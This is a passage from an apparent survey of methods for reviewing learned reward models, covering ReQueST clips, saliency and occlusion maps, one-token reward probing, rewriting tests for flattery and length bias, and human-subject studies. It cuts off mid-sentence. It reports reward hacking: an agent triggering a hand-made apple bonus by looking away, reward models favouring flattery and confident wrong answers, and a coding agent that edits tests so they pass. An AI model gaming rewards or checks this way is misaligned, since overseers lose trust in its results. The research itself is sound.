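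At the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate an average of one and fell off in about half its attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on the true reward, produced an agent that ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by contractors recording the exploration data. Removing the recordings that contained mistakes did not significantly change how safely the finished agent behaved.

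In the version with the red blocks, the ordinary agent mostly tampered with them and barely did the task. ReQueST was the only method that produced an agent able to do the task.

These results show that people can supply the data, but they give little evidence about whether people can state their own objectives this way, because the contractors were applying a rule that the researchers had written.

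### The apple the agent would not eat

The written rule had a flaw. The sketches go up as the agent approaches an apple, but eating the apple makes it disappear and the score falls to zero. The highest-scoring behaviour is therefore to walk up to an apple and stay there.

The agent's planner looks 100 steps ahead and makes each step count for 1% less than the one before. Standing next to an apple at the maximum score of 1 per step is therefore worth about 63. Eating the apple adds almost nothing unless another one is in view. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. This was meant to detect when a nearby apple suddenly vanished.

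The agent found another way to produce the pattern. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, turned back, and did it again.

Reviewing the reward model would probably not have caught either problem. In a clip of less than a second, an agent standing next to an apple looks like an agent about to eat it. The turning trick was even harder to find in advance, because the algorithm made its highest-scoring clips using the learned reward alone. Nobody saw the behaviour that scored highest under the learned reward and the bonus combined, which was what the agent pursued.

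A reviewer should therefore ask for clips that maximise the *complete* reward, including every part written by hand. ReQueST would have needed some changes to do this here, because it improves a clip through small adjustments that each raise the score slightly, and a bonus that switches on all at once provides no gradient. The agent's own planner didn't need a gradient, since it generated 128 random futures and picked the best. The reviewers could have used the simulator to watch the futures it picked.

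### Deciding that two rounds were enough

Rahtz and colleagues repeat the rounds until a person considers the reward model good enough. In their pseudo-code, the line that ends the loop carries the note "convergence judged by human". They stopped after two rounds, and they give no threshold or checklist that the model had to pass.

An appendix describes an attempt to judge the models. In principle, a person could watch the finished agent act in the simulator for a whole episode before deploying it, but the simulator didn't stay coherent for that long or match the real environment closely enough for this to work.

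They also tested the reward model on sketches they had held back from training, but the error on these sketches didn't predict the agent's performance well. This was partly because the sketched clips didn't necessarily cover the states the agent would visit, and partly because people found it hard to judge distances consistently in blurry video, while the bonus depended on exact values. The researchers began to build a more careful test set by hand but gave up because they would have needed one for each of six versions of the arena.

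The most informative check was to walk around the simulator using a keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward. A person could see immediately whether the reward rose as an apple came closer, or whether it responded to an apple behind a closed gate. This check was too slow for comparing many models. In the end, Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings according to how well the resulting agents did in the real environment, which they point out would be impossible in a real application. They write that they "ultimately didn't feel very satisfied with these techniques".

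This weakens the case for human approval more than the apple counts suggest. The researchers had designed the task, written the labelling rule and built the tools, yet they still resorted to deploying the agent to find out whether its reward model was good. The agent learned to behave fairly safely, but that isn't evidence that a person could have known beforehand that it would.

The same tools were more useful after something had gone wrong. In one episode, the agent saw an apple, turned round and walked away. The researchers looked at the futures its planner had rejected and found one in which it went to the apple. The reward model had not responded to the apple in that future, so the fault was there and not in the planner. Other failures began in the simulator, where apples appeared and disappeared and the predicted reward rose and fell with them.

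### What the method takes for granted

ReQueST needs a faithful simulator, because a poor one degrades both the evidence shown to users and the labels they give. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to sketch a reward of 0 when a video became too blurry to follow, the same reward as when the agent faced a wall. They also had to start the agent with the red blocks in view, since the simulator otherwise generated blocks in arbitrary places. More data helps, but a simulator they trained on 100,000 trajectories still had some of these faults.

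Discarding unclear clips is safer than guessing, but it leaves gaps in the data. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people could skip pairs of simulated Car Racing clips. Two people went through the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them (29%) because the simulator had produced nonsense, because the case was debatable, or for other reasons. If skipped clips cluster in particular situations, the reward model's scores there come from extrapolation, and the reviewer has no evidence about them either. A record of the skipped clips would at least show where those situations are.

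One response is to use people's judgments to repair the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) applies the usual formula for learning from comparisons to the simulator instead of the reward model, so the feedback improves predictions of what will happen without changing which outcomes count as good. A reviewer could then be working with two learned models shaped by human judgment, and would need to know which one a given label had changed.

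The simulator also has to learn what dangerous situations look like, ideally from situations that are close to dangerous but harmless. For example, someone can walk near the edge of a cliff and turn back. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between safe and broken. They suggest recording a robot dropping plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises to porcelain. Suitable data is also hard to collect for tasks that require expertise. Twenty contractors can explore an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely, and ordinary flying doesn't show how the helicopter behaves in an aerobatic loop.

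Finally, the person has to recognise the danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but may not hold for future systems that tamper with their own reward in ways people can't detect. The blocks in their study were easy to recognise because they were red and in plain view, and the instructions told contractors to keep away from them.

All three assumptions concern situations that people have recorded or thought of. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their agent performed adequately when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to treat grey as road and green as grass. A simulator trained only on grey roads and green grass would probably not produce a clip that reveals this, however many clips the user asked for.

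### Letting the user drive

Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST with a real user in Car Racing, and their computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to make each 50-step clip. The best ReQueST model used 75 clips, which meant four hours of waiting and about another hour and 40 minutes of labelling.

As an alternative, the researchers let the user drive inside the simulator. In ten drives of about 30 seconds each, the user could go round bends, leave the road on purpose and try anything else that seemed worth labelling. The researchers then randomly sampled clips from these drives. With the same kind of labels, the resulting agents collected more reward than ReQueST's at every number of labels tested. The best model's advantage over ReQueST's best was only weakly significant (p = 0.06, over ten test drives for each), and the car went onto the grass equally often with both. On one measure of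 diversity, the user's clips scored 25.6 and ReQueST's scored 14.4.

Safety improved when the user also explained their preferences by saying whether each clip was safe before comparing the two. If only one was safe, the reward model treated it as the clear winner. If both were, it treated the user's choice as a weaker preference. Cars trained this way slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, though in one comparison of the two methods they also collected significantly less reward.

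Five minutes of driving seems a better way to teach a reward model than four hours of waiting, but it leaves out the most useful part of a review. The user's drives do not depend on the reward model, so they contain the mistakes that the user can imagine and not necessarily the ones the model rewards. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the few situations covered only by ReQueST are probably rare ones that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. That is reasonable if the goal is a good average drive, but a reviewer most needs to see the rare situations that the model scores highly.

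The two approaches combine easily, as they also point out. A user could teach the model by driving and then ask for a round or two of optimised clips. At the speed they measured, a set of four would take 13 minutes, which is not long for a final look at what the model scores highest.

### Inventing cases without a simulator

Language models can also supply the hypothetical cases, and in *PRIMT* (2025) they write whole trajectories. When one trajectory is clearly preferred to another, a language model identifies the steps that seem to explain the preference and edits only those, so that the new version should no longer be preferred. The reward model can then learn which steps made the difference. A human reviewer could also use the two versions to check whether the score changes for the right reason, although in *PRIMT* AI models make the judgments.

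In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do without a simulator. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first draw up together a short list of things that matter. For pandemic policy, the list might include the number of people in critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown and the hospital capacity. An imagined trajectory consists of a total for each item, drawn at random from a plausible range. The algorithm picks pairs of trajectories whose ranking is still uncertain and that differ in at most two items. A question might be whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than a looser one with more. The answers determine each item's weight.

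This is close to λ = 0 in ReQueST's trade-off, because nothing checks whether a lockdown of that length could lead to that number of cases. The method still worked well in some tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared how each learned reward and the true reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). For one version of an insulin-dosing task, a reward function that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. When a language model instead used the same description to compare imagined trajectories, the reward learned from those comparisons scored 0.85. In one version of a traffic task, however, the comparisons did worse than the direct approach.

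Questions like these are attractive for human approval because two short lists of totals are much easier to compare than two blurry videos, and they can cover months of policy instead of less than a second of play. But a doctor who is asked to compare two impossible patients may reject the question, or may answer about the most similar patients who could exist. Every comparison in the experiments came from either the true reward function or a language model, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that could never happen, and propose a study with domain experts to find out.

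## Inspecting the reward model itself

A clip shows a reviewer what a reward model scores highly, but not which part of the clip led to the high score. To find that out, someone usually makes a heat map of the input, which suggests what the score depends on, and then alters the input to check whether the suggestion is right.

### Saliency maps, occlusion maps and counterfactual inputs

Michaud and colleagues adapted three tools for this. The quickest is a gradient saliency map. For each number x_i in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, it shows the size of

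∂R/∂x_i

which is how fast the reward R changes as that number changes. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the values at once. But they only describe tiny changes. Suppose a driving model outputs 1 whenever the brake light on the dashboard is brighter than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, even though turning the light off would remove the whole reward.

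An occlusion map uses bigger changes. A program blurs each region of the image in turn and records how far the reward model's output moves. For example, if a frame scores 0.80 (these numbers are made up), blurring the road might lower the score to 0.78 while blurring the dashboard light lowers it to 0.15, so the light would stand out on the heat map. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for small images in which single pixels matter, and blurring for larger ones in which an object covers many pixels. They also tried four more elaborate methods, which performed poorly.

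A counterfactual input is one that reviewers build to distinguish between two explanations of a reward model's scores. For example, one frame might show the car braking with a broken dashboard light, and another might show it cruising with the light on. A model that rewards sensible braking would score these frames differently from one that rewards the light. Such inputs take time to make, so the heat map helps reviewers choose which ones are worth making.

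### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models under unusually easy conditions, using the true reward on recordings of an expert agent rather than noisy human labels.

The first test was the grid task, in which the goal block sits in either the top left or the bottom right corner of an 11 by 11 pixel image. The reward model receives the images from before and after each move. The true reward is 1 if the agent in the second image covers the goal's position from the first.

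A model that followed this rule would need both images, but nearly all the gradient was in the second one. This led the researchers to guess the simpler rule already described, 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. The recordings fitted both rules, so they made three inputs by hand to tell them apart:

| Altered input | True reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
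| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | a large negative number |

The first two results fit the guess, but the third doesn't, because a rule that outputs only 0 or 1 can't produce a negative number. The model seems instead to start from a baseline of about 1 and subtract reward for the goal blocks in view. Nobody could have learned this from the heat map, which showed where the model was sensitive but not what it computed.

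### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then studied Atari games, where the reward model takes the last four frames as input and should output 1 when the player scores a point. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the occlusion map was brightest around the ball, as one would hope. But in the submarine game Seaquest, it was brightest around the score display.

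The difference came from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it at the moment the player earns the point, so the model only has to detect a change in the display's pixels, without interpreting the digits or the submarines. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

To test the guess, the researchers erased the display. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

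### False alarms and false comfort

A reviewer who saw these results would probably approve the Breakout model and reject the other two. Training agents on the models gives a less tidy picture. The gridworld model, despite its odd rule, trained agents that did well. In the Atari games, agents trained on the learned reward did much worse than agents trained on the true one:

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Share of true-reward result |
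|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | erased | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | erased | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout model, whose heat map looked sensible, did no better on this measure than the Seaquest model that relied on the score display. The figures have no error ranges, so the small differences between percentages mean little. But they provide no evidence that the model with the sensible heat map was the better reward model.

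Michaud and colleagues explain that inspection predicts little about an agent's behavior because their tools treat every change in output as equally important, while the behavior depends mostly on how the states rank. If the best state scores 1.00 and the second best 0.99, swapping the scores changes each output by only 0.01 but sends the agent to the wrong state. Potential shaping can change every output without changing which behavior is optimal, so *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* uses such changes to simplify a reward before anyone inspects it.

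When inspection finds a strange dependency, a sensible next step is to check whether the agent could exploit it. In Seaquest, the agent can change the score display only by scoring points, so it has no easy way to cheat. But if an office assistant's reward model relied on a "tasks completed" counter, the assistant might be able to edit the counter, and the dependency would then be a serious fault.

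Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can miss problems, so finding none could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Reading too much into a heat map

Breakout agents are well known for opening a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball up behind it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested whether one agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as its saliency map seems to confirm by showing a bright area around the tunnel. The test mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the new one in the same way, but the map did not show the same brightness around it, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was and not just on its being a tunnel.

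They also reviewed 11 papers in which other researchers used such maps, and found 46 claims about what an agent was attending to. Forty of these included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The researchers tried freezing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse to varying degrees, mostly by dying earlier, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Maps can therefore look alike even when the agent behaves differently. Enemies also looked brighter when they were near the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship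 between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but explain it poorly. They studied policies, but people compute the maps the same way for reward models. Blurring part of the image also creates a picture that matches no possible state of the game, so the network may respond to it in ways it never would during play. Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the game's state and render the image again.

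They also recommend writing each claim so that it could turn out false, stating what is bright on the map, what the system has supposedly learned, and what should follow. For the Seaquest model, the claim would be that the score display is bright, that the model has learned to reward changes in it, and that erasing it will therefore spoil the output. The experiment tested this claim and did not contradict it.

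### Counterfactual trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a stretch of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state. This can show how a reward model scores a multi-step plan, which single altered images can't. If a car earns an average reward of 4 for driving straight on and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, the reviewer can guess that the model penalises swerving. The alternative comes from real actions in the environment, so it is always possible.

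Most alternatives would teach a reviewer very little, so a search algorithm picks those that do well on six criteria:

- a large difference in reward between the two versions
- close similarity between them in other respects
- novelty compared with the pairs already shown
- a starting point where the choice of action matters
- a high reward for the alternative, since a trained agent is more likely to behave that way
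- short length

The method requires an agent already trained on the reward model, both to supply the original behaviour and to identify the important moments. A reviewer who wants to use the method before approving the reward model therefore has to train a trial agent in a safe setting first.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a small gridworld in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building. They used a neural network in place of a human reviewer. The network learned from 800 pairs described by 46 hand-made features, then predicted the rewards of pairs it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward model's true outputs, explaining about a third of the variation. It learned much less from randomly generated pairs.

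That is a modest result for a network trained on 800 examples, far more than most reviewers would look at. The best search algorithm took about 15 seconds per pair, or over three hours for the full set. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the reward model, which often gave different rewards to situations that looked the same. Of the selection criteria, the size of the reward difference helped the network most, and short length hardly helped at all. The researchers expect short length to help people more, because people, unlike a network, can't compare dozens of features at once.

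### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. If responses are very short, researchers can test the reward model on every possible response, which would be impossible with images.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten open reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The models had vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of computer code and emoji.

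Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first, with the rare word "sonder" close behind, and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of code. Scraps of code are easy to score low, so the second list contains little evidence about how the model treats harmful text. A reviewer who checks that the lowest-scoring answers look bad would still approve both models.

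Both lists also had words for groups of people near the bottom, including "homosexuals" in one and "blacks" in the other. To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items in the visitors' choices and about 6,600th on average in the models' scores. The researchers suspect that such groups appear in the training data mostly in responses that annotators rejected as harmful, but they didn't test this. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, though a gap that large would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

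The models also disagreed with one another. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It averaged 0.55 between models, so two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and 0.29 between models and visitors, or about 65% of pairs. Approval of one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with a similar purpose and leaderboard position.

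When the researchers changed "greatest" to "worst" in the question, some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both versions and many scored badly on both, so the ranking did not simply reverse. More common words also tended to score higher, which may carry over from the language models that developers had built the reward models on.

The researchers could not try every answer longer than one token, so they used a search that starts from a string of x's and swaps tokens to raise the score. For the first of the two models above, the best single token scored 4.6, while a three-token answer made up of two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. Asterisks often mark bold type, so a reviewer might guess that the model rewards formatting, and could test this by scoring the same word with and without them.

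Most of the longer winning answers were ungrammatical, so a trained language model may never produce anything like them. The same concern applies to Reddy and colleagues' unrealistic clips.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

For ordinary responses, the equivalent of moving the bricks is rewriting the text so that only one thing changes. This is hard because a language model that lengthens an answer may also correct a mistake or change the tone, either of which may explain a change in the reward model's score.

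Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, control for the side effects of rewriting by rewriting each answer twice. For example, a language model makes an answer longer, then rewrites the longer version to remove the added length. The reward model's scores are compared for these two rewrites, not the original. Any side effects of rewriting should be in both texts and roughly cancel.

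The researchers applied this to length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. On average, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time, and on jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time.

Without the human judgments for comparison, a reviewer would have worried about lists and overlooked flattery. The tested models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but for different questions, so they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

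Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time, and a model trained on those choices can learn to favor lists as a rule. The researchers then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose to 44.4% on flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists, because the models had not been overusing those features beforehand.

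Attempts to correct a reward model's preference for long answers can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to wrong ones on school maths problems, using a short and a long version of each correct answer (averaging 171 and 477 words). An older model picked the correct answer no more often than chance when it was short and far more often when it was long, so a test in which good answers happened to be longer would have made the model look competent. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, penalised the long correct answers, and a reviewer checking only for a preference for length would have missed this.

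All five reward models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure." Adding such a phrase to the correct answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

### Looking inside the network

A reviewer with access to the network can also look at the numbers it computes between reading a response and scoring it. These activations form a long list h for each response. To find how the network represents length, Fein and colleagues averaged h over long answers, averaged it over short answers to the same questions, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction gives

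h′ = h − (p·h)p

For example, with h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is h′ = (0, 4). The final layer then scores h′ instead of h. If the bias disappears, the direction carried it, so the method can test a guess about which direction carries a bias as well as remove the bias.

It significantly reduced the biases about length and expressions of doubt, without significantly harming accuracy on a standard benchmark. Unlike those biases, flattery and sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles did not correspond to a single direction, so a reviewer who finds either one can't expect a quick fix.

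This approach still requires someone to think of the bias first. Sparse autoencoders look for features without being told what to look for. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a small network to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list z that is nearly all zeros, and to reconstruct the original from it. With 4,096 activations, as in the larger of the two language models they used, z has 65,536 entries, and the network keeps only the 192 largest. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable feature of the text. The reward is a weighted sum:

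R = Σ z_i w_i

A reviewer can see which few features produced a score, and can change one feature's weight w_i without affecting the score of any response in which that feature is inactive. *SparseRM* (2025) likewise puts a simple scoring layer on top of features from a sparse autoencoder.

The sum is exact, but the names of the features are guesses. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, describe each feature after reading passages that activate it. It described one feature with a positive weight as calculations and programming. The reward model might therefore favour correct working, or only text that looks like working, and the description doesn't show which. Like the heat maps, these descriptions are a starting point for testing. A first test would be to change the final figure in a worked solution and check whether the feature stays active.

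Software can now run much of this loop. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for why a reward model scored one response above another, then tests them on counterfactual responses and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs scored by one model, it found six possible ways to hack the reward, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on data aimed at these weaknesses improved three reward models on two tests of bias. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations identified real weaknesses, though 50 pairs will only contain fairly common features.

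### Rewards that people can read

Some rewards consist of code, a decision tree or written instructions, so people can read them without needing a heat map. Reading is especially good for finding omissions. The hand-written laundry reward in *ALOE* penalizes hitting the table and shaking the garment, but not tearing it. A reader who checks the list for tearing can see this in a minute. To find the same omission in a learned model, they would need to test it on pictures of torn shirts and have some confidence that its response to them was typical.

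A person can understand every line of a rule and still not know what behaviour will satisfy it. Rahtz and colleagues wrote their own bonus for eating apples but did not foresee that an agent would collect it by looking away. Readers can also judge a rule too harshly, as they might with the shaped reward that penalises a robot for folding a shirt.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar problems with automatic checkers for language models. A checker that compares a final answer with the known solution is easy to read, but it gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The rule "all tests pass" is even clearer, but a programming agent that can edit the tests can satisfy it without fixing the program. Reading the rule would not reveal this fault, because the fault lies in the agent's permissions.

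Decision trees fall between code and neural networks. Each path through a tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shirt is flat and whether the sleeves are inside its outline, and ends in a score. A reviewer can check every path in a small tree, but a tree with ten questions on each path can have 1,024 paths. Wehner and colleagues note that restricting a reward to a readable form can make it perform worse. Another option is to keep the neural network and have the reviewer inspect a tree fitted to imitate it, but Michaud and colleagues object that the network may contain faults that the tree doesn't reproduce. The agent would still pursue the network's reward, including any faults the reviewer couldn't see in the tree.

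Written rubrics raise the same difficulty. Anyone can read a rubric that awards, say, two points for answering the question and one for admitting uncertainty. But a language model usually does the grading, so the score also depends on how that model applies the words. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings in which a trained model can exploit its judge's blind spots. Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial language models as judges, without training them as reward models, and found that they chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A grader may therefore reward flattery even if the rubric never mentions it. A reviewer can test for this by adding a compliment to an answer and checking whether its grade goes up under the same rubric.

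## How well people judge a learned objective

Clips and altered inputs help only if the reviewer interprets them correctly. Several experiments have tested how well people infer a system's objective. Most used small games or robot tasks in which the researchers knew the true reward function, so they could check people's answers against it.

### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests for a person who has just had a robot's reward function explained to them:

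1. Free response: say in their own words what the robot takes into account and what matters most.
2. Feature selection: pick the features the robot uses from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, and give them relative weights.
3. Preference: look at several trajectories and choose the one the robot's reward function scores highest.
4. Best demonstration: do the task in the way that they think would earn the most reward.

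The first two tests use the same scoring method. The researchers list the features the person named and every comparison between two weights, then make the same list for the true function. The score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

For example, suppose the objective of a robot carrying coffee gives most weight to staying away from people, then to keeping the cup upright, then to staying low over the table. That makes six items, three features and three comparisons between them. Someone who gets the first two features right but thinks the third is distance from a laptop also lists six items. Three items appear on both lists (two features and the comparison between them) and nine appear on at least one, so the mark is 1/3.

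The third test is marked by the share of correct choices. The fourth uses

1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ\*)

where ξ\* is the best possible trajectory and ξ_H is the person's. If the best trajectory earns 10 and the person's earns 8, the mark is 0.8. But adding 90 to both totals raises it to 0.98, although nothing about the ranking has changed. If the best trajectory earns −10 and the person's earns −20, the mark is 2, which is higher than the mark for a perfect demonstration. Anyone who uses this test on a learned reward model, whose zero point is often arbitrary, has to fix the scale first.

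*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) analysed people's results on four such measures and found that the measures fell into two groups. One group reflected whether people knew the features and weights, and the other whether they knew what behaviour would follow. A reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge. The designers of Rahtz and colleagues' apple-eating agent knew the features and weights but didn't know what behaviour would follow from them.

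A person could get full marks on all four tests for a reward function that rewards the robot for spilling the coffee, so approval also requires comparing the function with what the user wants. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, point out that the same measures can be used to compare the agent's reward function with the person's own. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of whether a reward function matches a person's preferences, intended for the engineers who design rewards.

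### Describing the reward or showing behaviour

Sanneman and Shah planned to compare six kinds of explanation. Three describe the reward function itself by listing every feature and its weight, only the most important features, or a few broader concepts that each combine several features. The other three show behaviour through the best and worst trajectories, a summary of the states in which a wrong action would have the worst consequences, or a breakdown of the reward the agent expects from each action. Sanneman and Shah predicted that describing the reward function would work better for simple tasks and showing behaviour would work better for complex ones.

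The results appeared in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. But giving them the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity. Abstractions were the next best for understanding, and with many features, they were also associated with lower workload and better participant ratings. So the prediction about complex tasks seems to have been wrong, at least when complexity means the number of features.

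This is a problem for methods like ReQueST, which rely on showing people behaviour, but it may not be possible to do much better. Sanneman and Shah planned their comparison around linear reward functions, which are weighted sums of features that a person can name. A neural network trained on camera images has no such list of features, so its reviewer can't use the explanation that worked best. The nearest substitute is an abstraction, such as the features found by a sparse autoencoder, but somebody has to check that it is accurate. In Sanneman's later experiments, the right abstraction also depended on the task and the person.

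Sanneman, Tucker and Shah generate abstractions automatically. If X is the original features, Y the reward and Z the groups into which the features are sorted, their method looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

The first term is the number of bits about the reward that the groups preserve. The second is the number of bits about the features that a person has to take in. A larger β produces coarser groups. Suppose a robot crosses eight equally common kinds of ground, four of which earn a reward of 1 and four a reward of 9. Naming the exact kind takes 3 bits, while naming only which of the two reward groups it belongs to takes 1 bit and loses no information about the reward.

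The researchers tested this on a navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples. In both, explanations with more bits went with higher workload, and explanations that described the reward less accurately went with poorer understanding of the features. Accuracy was related to people's understanding of *behaviour* only in the navigation task. The pictures in the colour task were more complicated, which may be why.

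A summary made this way could hide the case a reviewer most needs to see. For example, a cliff edge that the robot meets once in 10,000 steps contributes very little to either term, so with a large enough β, the method may group it with gravel. A reviewer who uses automatic summaries should therefore ask separately for the lowest-scoring features, however rare.

### Predicting a tank

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019) tested 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game where its tank had to attack one of four objects at each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

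One group saw only the game and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, the third reward bars, and the fourth both. The bars showed how much future reward the agent expected from each possible action, split into six types such as damage to an enemy fort. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before they saw what it did. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

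Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). In pooled comparisons, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The study also came close to testing a real review, because the agent had an unplanned fault. During training it sometimes picked targets at random, so it occasionally hit its friends. Its estimates of future reward still included those accidents after training, when it no longer acted at random. The reward bars therefore showed large expected losses from damage to friends, often even for attacks on enemies. Only eight participants pointed this out, about one in eight of those who had seen the reward bars.

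That is a low rate, although nobody had asked the participants to look for faults. The fault was also in the agent's predictions, not in its reward function, which the researchers had written. Reviewing a reward model is a somewhat different job, but the reviewer would also have to notice that a number on a chart is too large.

Participants' accuracy depended more on the turn than on the tools. On four of the 14 turns, at least 75% of participants with neither tool predicted correctly. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing. On three turns, the group with both tools did worst and the group with neither did best. One participant with neither tool correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tools tried to combine the agent's health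 with the targets' allegiance and health, and predicted incorrectly.

Using both tools also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both tools ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, add that the combination placed a disproportionately high cognitive load on participants.

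Saliency maps seem to help most when the fault shows up as a bright spot in the wrong place. The 2020 paper describes an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues in which the maps helped people without AI training find agents that relied on hints the researchers had added to the screen. But the maps are generally hard to read. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people watched a clip of Pacman and judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second, while random guessing would give 50%. A reviewer who first sees these maps during an approval may need practice before their judgment is reliable.

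### Watching the robot, or being told what is wrong

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares two ways of helping people correct a learned reward function, using a real robot arm carrying a mug across a table.

The difficulty they address is that a robot can't tell from demonstrations whether a person doesn't care about something or just wasn't paying attention to it. They assume that the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

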